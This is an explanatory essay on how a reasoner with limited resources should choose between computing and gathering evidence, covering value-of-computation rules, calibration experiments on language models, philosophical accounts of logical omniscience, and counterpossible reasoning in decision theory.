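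*Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the mistake with a fuller definition. It defines the value of a computation as how much the decision improves if the program performs it and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. By this definition, the first digit is worth 30 cents. Nicholas Hay and colleagues had put the problem in a standard mathematical form in 2012. In that form, each computation moves the program from one state of belief to another and incurs a cost, and the program collects the value of its best action when it stops.

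Finding the best policy for this process is usually much harder than solving the original problem. Ten computations can be run in 3,628,800 different orders, even before the program takes earlier results into account. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that Russell and Wefald considered the optimal solution intractable. Hay and colleagues therefore used a "myopic" rule, based only on the immediate gain, which still outperformed programs that did no metareasoning. Choosing computations at random takes less computing power but leads to the worst decisions.

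A myopic rule ends the regress by having the program score each computation with a quick formula, without checking whether the formula is worth using. The program's designer can check that by running the program on many problems and comparing rules. Such testing works for a program that faces thousands of similar problems, but it helps much less when a person faces a single unusual decision.

### Processing old data or buying new

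A reasoner that can both think and observe should compare the two by expected gain minus cost. In the earlier example, a file held two equally accurate readings of an unknown quantity, and the computer had processed one of them, leaving a variance of 1/2. If the expected cost of errors is $12 times the variance, it is now $6.

Processing the second reading would lower the variance to 1/3 and the expected cost by $2, to $4. Buying and processing a third reading instead would save the same $2, but the reasoner would also have to pay for the reading, so it should process the one it already has. After that, more computation on the existing readings would not lower the expected cost, and a third reading would lower it only from $4 to $3. The third reading is worth buying if its price and processing cost total less than $1.

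New data can be worth processing first when they are much more accurate than the old. If the new reading had an error variance of 0.1 instead of 1, processing it instead of the second reading would reduce the expected cost from $6 to $1. This would save $5 rather than $2, so the new reading would be the better choice at any price below $3. Then processing the second reading as well would save only about 8 cents more.

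These sums are easy because the reasoner knows exactly how informative each reading is. It also knows which part of its uncertainty comes from unprocessed data. The Gaussian process methods described earlier could not calculate that part without a lot of computation.

### Climate statements, with and without a search engine

Language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some can search the web, so researchers can give the same model more time to think or more evidence. The experiments below test whether either helps. None of them required a model to choose between thinking and gathering evidence when both used up limited resources. Most of the models tested are small or older than the leading ones of late 2026, so their exact scores matter less than the comparisons.

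*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could identify the level of confidence that climate scientists had given to 300 statements in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The researchers removed the scientists' labels and asked models to choose between "low", "medium", "high" and "very high" for each statement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7 per cent right by reasoning alone and 89.3 per cent when it could search the web. Three people with no expertise in climate science got 36.2 per cent.

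The searches may have found the labels themselves. The published reports are free online and give each label in brackets at the end of its sentence, so anyone who finds the sentence also finds the answer. Lacombe and colleagues describe no attempt to block the reports or to check which pages the model read. They conclude that access to the right evidence limits these models more than reasoning does, but the result may show only that copying an answer is easier than guessing it.

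The experiment still fits the distinction between logical and empirical uncertainty, because a label records what a group of scientists decided, which nobody can deduce from the sentence alone. But it is hard to say how much of the model's uncertainty was empirical. The reports were public before Google released the model, and Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may have been in models' training data. If the model's parameters still contain a label in some form, uncertainty about it is logical, because enough computation could recover it. Otherwise, the model has to look the label up.

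Lacombe and colleagues also varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash could write before answering.

| Thinking budget in tokens | Labels correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64 to 192, at best | 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

The early improvement amounts to ten statements out of 300 and could easily be chance. The later drop is larger, but accuracy returned to its starting level at the longest budget. In a second test, the model judged how strongly experts think various substances and exposures cause cancer, and its accuracy fell from 66.9 to 62.4 per cent as soon as it began to reason. Together, the tests provide some evidence that reasoning made the guesses worse and little evidence that it improved them.

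The paper's best-known claim is that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but its measure of confidence is unusual. The researchers scored the scientists' confidence labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", and compared the average of the model's guesses with the average of the real labels. The model's average was 6 per cent too high with no reasoning and 21.3 per cent too high with a budget of 384 tokens. The model therefore overestimated how confident the scientists were. The experiment did not measure the model's confidence in its own guesses, which is what calibration usually refers to.

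### Tests on mathematics

Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a well-posed problem contains all the information needed to solve it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, wrote 47 puzzles in mathematics and logic that have tempting wrong answers. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on the eighth day, which it starts at 7 metres. The tempting answer is ten days, because the frog gains a net 1 metre per day. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered the puzzles under four sets of instructions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1.

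| Instruction | Correct | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Reason briefly | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Reason step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

The paper concludes that more reasoning can worsen calibration, citing a calibration error of 0.044 for direct answers and 0.104 for brief reasoning. These figures cannot be right if the table's gaps between confidence and accuracy are correct. Calibration error is the average size of that gap across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. It can never be smaller than the overall gap, so an error of 0.044 is impossible if the overall gap is 0.493.

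If the table is correct, the most thorough reasoning halved the model's overconfidence. The improvement came entirely from better answers, since the model's stated confidence was near 100 per cent throughout. The result is also uncertain because only 42 per cent of the responses were usable. Hiremath and Hiremath note that a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure, which would make the remaining answers look overconfident.

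A much larger experiment gives a better idea of what determines a model's confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, and tested them on 1,000 others. Before reasoning, each model estimated its chance of solving the problem, and training rewarded estimates that matched its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimated the chance that its answer was correct, and training rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones.

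The two estimates should be related like a physicist's credences before and after a derivation. If a model gives itself a 0.6 chance of solving a problem, it might finish half its attempts with a confidence of 0.9 and the other half with 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the later estimates are much more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

Finlay and colleagues compared this method with several others. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

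| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.50 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Confidence after reasoning only, best calibrated version | 78.9% | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Confidence before and after | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.81 |

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of more than seven. Both models started from the same checkpoint, trained on the same problems and reasoned before answering. The overconfidence in the first row therefore comes from what the training rewarded and is not an inevitable result of reasoning. The researchers chose the best stage of each model's training by its results on the test problems, which probably makes all the scores look slightly better than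 they should.

The table also bears on logical uncertainty, because the models received no new observations between their two confidence estimates and had only done the calculation. Confidence after reasoning was a better guide to which answers were right than confidence before it. The difference was greater in the larger model, at about 0.80 after reasoning and 0.51 before. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because estimates made before reasoning are harder to train. Finlay and colleagues found that these estimates tended to collapse to a few values unless the model was first trained on them separately.

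A model that can judge its own calculations may still be poor at recognising when it lacks a fact. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered from memory, every version of the larger model got about 5 per cent right or less. The version trained only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.942, so it was nearly certain of answers that were nearly all wrong. Training on both estimates reduced the error to 0.399, but the same model's error on mathematics was 0.022. Learning to judge uncertainty that calculation can resolve only partly improved the model's judgement of factual uncertainty, which calculation mostly can't resolve.

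### Videos with the evidence removed

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested missing evidence directly. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of questions about short videos and gave them to 16 models that accept video or images. Only one question in each pair has an answer that the model can find from the video. In half of the pairs, the researchers removed the answer by changing the video, either putting a wall in front of the outcome or stopping the recording before tumbling dice or falling balls had settled. In the other half, they kept the video and asked a faulty question, such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

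The simulated dice obey fixed laws, but a tiny difference in their position or speed changes how they land, and the video doesn't show either precisely enough to predict the outcome. More thought cannot make up for the missing measurements, so the right response is to say that the outcome is unclear.

The models rarely did so. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined to answer 49 per cent of the unanswerable questions when given no hint that it could decline. The effect of reasoning varied between model families.

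| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 10% |

The GPT-5 figure is for the "high" reasoning setting, and a separate Pro version reached 18 per cent. Reasoning did raise GPT-5's accuracy, from 64 to 70 per cent, on questions that were answerable from the available evidence.

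Pramono and colleagues present Qwen3-VL as a case in which reasoning made a model less likely to admit doubt, but the results of their original tests, broken down by type of question, make this less clear. Where a wall hid the outcome, the reasoning version of Qwen declined to answer 12.0 per cent of the questions and the ordinary version 14.1 per cent. Where the recording stopped early, the figures were 12.1 and 12.9 per cent. The differences were larger on faulty questions, where the reasoning version declined 19.9 per cent and the ordinary version 33.8 per cent for the videos with walls, and 71.7 and 82.3 per cent for the others. Reasoning therefore hurt Qwen mainly on faulty questions and made little difference where the video lacked the needed evidence. Reasoning did help Gemini 2.5 Flash with missing evidence, raising the share of questions it declined from 4.9 to 15.1 per cent for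 hidden outcomes and from 20.4 to 24.5 per cent for recordings that stopped early.

Changing the instructions had a far greater effect than reasoning. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 on its high setting declined 57 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 10 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83 per cent, up from 30. Neither model wrongly declined more than 5 per cent of the answerable questions, so the added caution applied mostly to the unanswerable ones. The videos were the same as before, which suggests that the earlier answers came more from a trained tendency to answer than from an inability to tell that something was missing.

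Measurements inside a smaller version of Qwen3-VL support this explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a question was answerable, then tested it on a different type of scene or question. At its best, and using the most favourable layer of the network, it ranked an unanswerable case above an answerable one 91 per cent of the time. It worked almost as well on cases where the model went on to invent an outcome.

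They then shifted the model's activity in the direction associated with missing evidence. When the model was instructed to admit ignorance, this raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 11 to 54 per cent. Under the ordinary instructions, the share rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. In two other families of models, the shift had a clear effect even without the instruction to admit ignorance, so how much a signal of missing evidence affects the answer seems to depend on the model.

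## What must a reasoner with limited resources represent?

A classifier could often detect from a video model's internal activity that a question had no answer, yet the model usually answered it anyway. People also fail to use information they have. What a bounded reasoner needs to store depends partly on what happens when someone doubts a necessarily true claim.

Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* describes two such cases. In one, a weak chess player makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in two moves. A friend could explain afterwards that the opponent's bishop can now reach a certain square, that the player then has only two replies, and that either reply allows mate. The player knew how all the pieces move and would have agreed with every step.

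The other case is the rule that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Schwarz explained it to his ten-year-old daughter using only facts she already knew. A number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. Dividing the number by 3 therefore leaves the same remainder as dividing a + b by 3. For example, 57 is 45 + 12, and 12 is divisible by 3, so 57 is too.

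Schwarz points out that "credence" is a theoretical term. We can observe that people lose at chess or say they don't know a digit of pi, but we can't observe a credence below 1 in a necessary truth. Their behaviour has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What went wrong for the chess player |
|---|---|
| Impossible worlds | The player gave credence to a world in which the move is safe |
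| Doubt about words | The player was unsure what "this move is safe" expresses |
| Fragments | The player kept the relevant facts in separate stores |
| Access | The player had the information, but not in a form that could guide the move |

### Impossible worlds and unclear words

In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed that people take seriously some worlds that look possible but aren't. Building on this idea, Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* treats a person's credence in a claim as the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, including the impossible ones. Someone can then be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and still doubt Goldbach's conjecture, even if the axioms imply it.

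Schwarz asks what the chess player's impossible world would be like. The player knew that the bishop could reach the square and that it would pose a threat there, so a world where either is false doesn't match what the player was thinking. No other description of the world seems to match it either.

Defenders can reply that a world need not be a place that anyone could describe in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains that some of them treat a world as something that represents claims, for instance by containing sentences. The player's world may contain "the bishop can reach that square" and "this move is safe" but leave out the line of play that connects them. The entry also reports the worry that such worlds are no improvement on a list of the sentences a person accepts. That worry is weaker for credences. A player who suspects a trap may be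 70 per cent confident that the move is safe, and a weighted collection of worlds can represent that degree of confidence, but a single list cannot.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defends the standard picture by treating apparent logical doubt as doubt about empirical facts, such as what a word means. Schwarz gives the example of someone out walking in a T-shirt who is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so the person's doubt is about the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, someone who doubts that a dodecahedron has 12 faces may not know what the word means. Ordinary probability theory can handle such empirical doubts.

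This works for the dodecahedron but not for the two test cases. The chess player didn't have to put anything into words to blunder, and Schwarz's daughter learned nothing about the meaning of "divisible". Stalnaker's defenders can answer that a person may know every word in a sentence and still not see what the sentence claims. This is true of many long sentences, but the meanings of the words and the rules of grammar together determine what a sentence says. Anyone who knows both and still can't tell what it says hasn't finished reasoning, so their doubt about the words itself needs to be explained.

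### Information in the wrong place or the wrong form

David Lewis suggested in 1982 that a person's beliefs may be divided into separate fragments. Similarly, a judge who hears two witnesses contradict each other can draw conclusions from each person's testimony without combining them into one absurd story. On this view, the chess player knew about the bishop in one fragment and about the possible replies in another, and never brought them together. Schwarz's daughter likewise knew about place value and about multiples of 3, but had not combined the two.

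Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but too crude. People can typically combine two or three relevant facts but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. A defender could add a limit on how many fragments a person can merge at once, but that limit would then supply most of the explanation. It also wouldn't help within a single fragment, which contains every consequence of its contents if it obeys the axioms of probability. The rules of arithmetic are short enough to fit in one fragment, so a person who held them there would, on this model, already know whether any forty-digit number is prime.

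Schwarz himself thinks the chess player had all the information but could not retrieve it in the form needed to choose a move. Printed telephone directories had the same limitation. They listed subscribers by name, so a reader could find a person's number in seconds but might need days to find the name that went with a given number, even though the directory contained both answers. Similarly, the player could quickly answer "can the bishop go there?" but not "is this move safe?", and the friend's explanation converted the first kind of information into the second.

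This account fits both test cases best, but it is only an outline so far. Schwarz wants a model that is more realistic than instant access to everything but doesn't depend on the details of how a brain stores information, and he admits that there may be no simple model of that kind. The outline also doesn't account for degrees of doubt. Anyone who knows the definition of pi has the information about its googolth digit in the same sense that the player had the information about the checkmate. A theory of access can explain why they can't produce the digit, but not why they should give each digit from 0 to 9 a credence of about 0.1. To do that, they need to spread credence over several answers, only one of which is possible, and impossible worlds are one way to keep track of those credences.

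### How badly behaved may an impossible world be?

Anyone who uses impossible worlds has to decide which ones to allow. Suppose they allow every collection of sentences. Some worlds then contain "it is raining" but not "it is raining or snowing". A person could put all their credence in those worlds, and would then be certain that it is raining but have no credence that it is raining or snowing. Skipper and Bjerring object that such a theory fails to account for the reasoning that ordinary people do manage.

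Even if the worlds obeyed a logic weaker than classical logic, people would have to know every consequence of their beliefs in that logic, and nobody does. This holds for intuitionistic logic, for example, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

Skipper and Bjerring show that a natural compromise, requiring worlds to respect only the inferences that everyone finds trivial, still leads to omniscience. If A implies B, then B can be proved from A in trivial steps. A world that contains A but lacks B must lack at least one line of that proof. The first line it lacks follows by a trivial step from earlier lines, all of which it contains, so the world breaks the rule. A world that respects every trivial step therefore contains everything that can be proved from its contents.

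We could soften the compromise by letting some worlds violate trivial steps, as long as the worlds violating any particular step have a total weight of at most 1 per cent. Someone certain of the premises would then need a credence of at least 0.9 in the conclusion of a ten-step proof, but a hundred-step proof would set no lower limit. This describes a mathematician who fears a slip somewhere in a long proof. It describes the chess player less well, because the player had no doubts about any step but never considered the right ones.

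### Counting the steps an agent can afford

Skipper and Bjerring conclude that it is a mistake to look for competence in the credences a person has at one moment. They allow every impossible world, and model competence as the ability to change one's credences by reasoning. Their agent has a set of inference rules and can take up to n steps. Getting from "it is cold, and it is windy and wet" to "it is wet" takes two steps, one to infer "it is windy and wet" and another to infer "it is wet" from that. With n = 1, the agent can take either step from the right starting point but not both in sequence, so being able to take each trivial step doesn't make it logically omniscient.

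When the agent reasons, it replaces each impossible world with one that contains the same sentences plus some that follow from them within n steps. The weights stay the same. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 in rain, and none of its worlds contains "it is raining or snowing". One step adds this sentence to all the worlds that contain "it is raining", and the agent's credence in it rises from 0 to 0.7. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A within n steps, an agent with a credence of x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B. The agent can also become certain of anything provable within n steps from no premises.

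The envelope bettor shows how this differs from conditioning. The bettor had a credence of 0.5 that a number was even and perfect and 0.3 that it was triangular, with a weight of 0.3 on the case where it was perfect but not triangular. Suppose the worlds in this case leave open whether the number is triangular. If the bettor can reach the proof, the bettor adds "it is triangular" to those worlds. Credence in a triangular number rises to 0.6, and credence in a perfect number stays at 0.5 instead of falling strangely, as it did under conditioning.

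But if those worlds contain "it is not triangular", the new sentence contradicts an old one, and the model keeps both. The bettor then has a credence of 0.6 that the number is triangular and 0.7 that it isn't. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) suggests a rule that would prevent this. A limited reasoner may use any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, provided it discards it as soon as a contradiction appears. Discarding the contradictory worlds and rescaling the rest gives the same credences as conditioning. The outcome depends on whether the bettor had ruled out a triangular number in those cases or had no view about it, and a single credence of 0.3 is compatible with either.

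In Skipper and Bjerring's model, a world may contain the sentences A and B without containing their conjunction, "A and B", so the usual formula for conditional credence, P(A and B)/P(B), no longer works. They replace the numerator with the total weight of the worlds that contain both A and B, which is enough to recover Bayes' theorem.

A bigger weakness is that Skipper and Bjerring's definition lets the agent add every sentence within n steps at once, so n limits the length of each chain of reasoning but not the total work. In the chess blunder, the opponent's move, the player's reply and the mating move make a chain of only three moves, and the player could follow any such chain. But with about 30 legal moves at each point, there are about 27,000 chains to look through, so the proof that the move was a mistake was short but hard to find. Skipper and Bjerring say that time or neural activity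 could replace steps as the measure. A count of all the steps taken would suit this case better.

Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what agents can infer, not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can, the model at least limits what they are obliged to infer. They also doubt that a formal theory should do more than this, since nobody expects such a theory to specify which evidence people should collect. But decision theory does assign a value to both collecting evidence and reasoning, which weakens their argument.

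### The coin-and-digit box

A reasoner needs more than a credence to choose between gathering data and computing. Suppose a box tosses a coin out of sight. On heads, it prints whether one digit of pi is odd or even, and the reasoner has already calculated that this digit is odd. On tails, it prints whether a second digit is odd or even, which the reasoner has not calculated. The coin and the second digit give four possible cases, each with a credence of 0.25.

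| | Second digit odd | Second digit even |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Prints "odd" | Prints "odd" |
| Tails | Prints "odd" | Prints "even" |

The reasoner's credence that the box will print "odd" is 0.75. Looking at the coin will change it to 1 on heads or 0.5 on tails. Calculating the second digit will change it to 1 if the digit is odd or 0.5 if it is even. Each result has probability 0.5, so before either step is taken, both offer the same possible changes in credence with the same probabilities. If the reasoner looks at the coin first, calculating the digit is useless after heads but determines what the box will print after tails.

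Suppose the reasoner can buy a ticket for $6 that pays $10 if the box prints "odd". Looking at the coin costs 10 cents and calculating the digit costs 60 cents.

| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Buy the ticket now | $1.50 |
| Calculate the digit, then decide | $1.40 |
| Look at the coin, then decide | $1.90 |
| Calculate the digit, and look at the coin if it is even | $2.35 |
| Look at the coin, and calculate the digit if it shows tails | $2.60 |

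The best plan is to take the cheaper step first and do the calculation only after tails. On its own, the calculation loses 10 cents compared with buying immediately. After tails it gains $1.40, because the reasoner would otherwise not buy the ticket, and after heads it wastes 60 cents.

### What the reasoner has to store

A reasoner that described the box only by sets of possible worlds could not have a credence of 0.75. Pi has the same digits in every possible world, so the credence would have to be 1 if the second digit is odd and 0.5 if it is even. The reasoner therefore has to assign credences to something more fine-grained than sets of worlds, such as sentences or the text of the box's program. Schwarz warns against assuming that people store everything as sentences, and a diagram or a chess position might also work. The reasoner must be able to assign different credences to two representations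 of the same fact until it connects them.

A limited reasoner also needs a record of what it has derived, which an omniscient reasoner would not. The two digits differ only in that the reasoner has calculated the first, and if it lost that result, its credence in "odd" would fall to 0.5. It also helps to store how it got each result. If the reasoner finds a fault in the program that calculated the first digit, it should doubt that digit again and not use the same program on the second.

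Knowing where a doubt comes from is just as important. After tails, the reasoner's credence is 0.5, and looking at the coin again will not change it. The reasoner can't always label its doubt "empirical" or "logical", because it can't tell how much of its original doubt is logical until it has calculated the second digit. It can still store the fact that the output depends on both the coin and the digit, and that the digit matters only on tails.

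The reasoner should use the costs in the table to choose its first step, since the coin and the digit are otherwise interchangeable. If looking at the coin cost 60 cents and the calculation cost 10 cents, the reasoner should calculate first. Real costs are rarely this clear, so the reasoner has to store estimates of them and of how likely each step is to produce an answer.

Finally, the reasoner has to forecast its own later credences. Its possible credences after either step, 1 and 0.5, average to its current credence of 0.75, as they should if it trusts its later reasoning. This average doesn't measure how useful the step is. If the box instead used a single hidden coin that favoured "odd" three times out of four, the credence would also be 0.75, but the reasoner wouldn't expect any calculation to change it. The forecast must also cover the reasoner's actions. Looking at the coin is part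 of a plan worth $2.60 only if the reasoner will actually calculate the digit after tails. If it expects to run out of time, looking is part of a plan worth $1.90.

### Considering outputs that will not happen

A reasoner faces a new difficulty when it forecasts actions it has yet to choose. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a program that always gives the same output in the same circumstances. It will choose exactly one action, but to choose well it has to compare that action with others. It must therefore work out what would follow if it produced an output that it logically cannot produce. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible.

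A reasoner that knows what it will do can't use conditioning to work out what would happen if it acted differently. It assigns every other action probability zero, so conditioning on one means dividing zero by zero. Keeping a little uncertainty about the choice avoids this problem but can lead to a bad choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Suppose the better action earns $10, the worse one earns $5, and repairing the damage costs $8. Conditional on taking the better action, the agent expects $2, so it prefers the worse one. It counts the repair bill against the better action, even though taking that action wouldn't cause the damage.

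Logical proof has a similar problem, because "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, apply a proof-searching method to a program that always outputs "Low". The outputs "High", "Med" and "Low" would earn 3, 2 and 1. The method looks for an output that it can prove earns 3. Since the program provably never outputs "Med", the method can prove that if the program outputs "Med", it earns 3. If the method tries "Med" before "High", it names "Med" as the best choice.

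An agent can even trap itself this way. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that may take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 earns more than taking the $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it could prove the statement "if I take the $5, I earn $5, and if I take the $10, I earn nothing". It would then take the $5, and both halves of the statement would be true, the second because an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false. So the statement would be true if it were provable, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, when such axioms prove that a statement would be true if provable, they also prove the statement itself. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, and more thinking doesn't correct the mistake.

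Proof search can also work well. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* applies it to Newcomb's problem, in which the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent proves that if it gives one output, it earns $1,000,000, and if it gives the other, it earns $1,000. It then chooses the output with the larger figure. One of these theorems has a false premise, but the comparison is still useful because the agent did not derive either figure from a proof of what it would do.

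Even without such traps, the agent has to decide what else would change if its output changed. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 3. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, holds the other program's choice fixed. If p is the chance that the other program cooperates, cooperating earns 2p on average and refusing earns 2p + 1, so the theory recommends refusing. Soares and Fallenstein reply that identical programs must produce identical outputs, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each. Many decision theorists reject this and think refusing is rational. Both sides need the agent to consider an output it won't produce, but they disagree about whether the other program's output would change with it.

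Soares and Fallenstein hold that the agent must represent which parts of the world run the same calculation as it does. The agent can easily recognise an exact copy of itself, but it is harder to recognise an equivalent program written in another language, or to represent a program that matches the agent's choice 80 per cent of the time.

Philosophers who study counterpossibles face a similar question about how far a change should spread. On the usual account, "if A were true, B would be true" means that B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B says. Yet it seems true that if Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed, and false that they would not have been. Adding impossible worlds to the account allows the first conditional to be true and the second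 false. But Timothy Williamson objects that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and continuing this way gives 0 = 1. Someone who gave no answers to a question would then have given one. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno reply that this absurd conclusion follows only if we keep supposing that 0 is 1, and that we should expect it under that supposition.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) is more optimistic about agents, arguing that they need only a narrow class of counterpossibles. An agent may have to ask how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's own program gave a different output, but not what would happen if 5 + 7 were 13. The paper calls the remaining difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and cites human decisions as evidence that reasonable methods exist.

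Lewis's fragments suggest one such method. The agent could examine each option in a separate compartment, where it supposes that it takes that option and ignores anything it has derived about its actual choice. It would also have to ignore part of its own source code, because otherwise it could derive the conclusion "I will take the $5" again. But it would still need enough of the code to work out the option's consequences, and nobody has found a general rule for which part to ignore.
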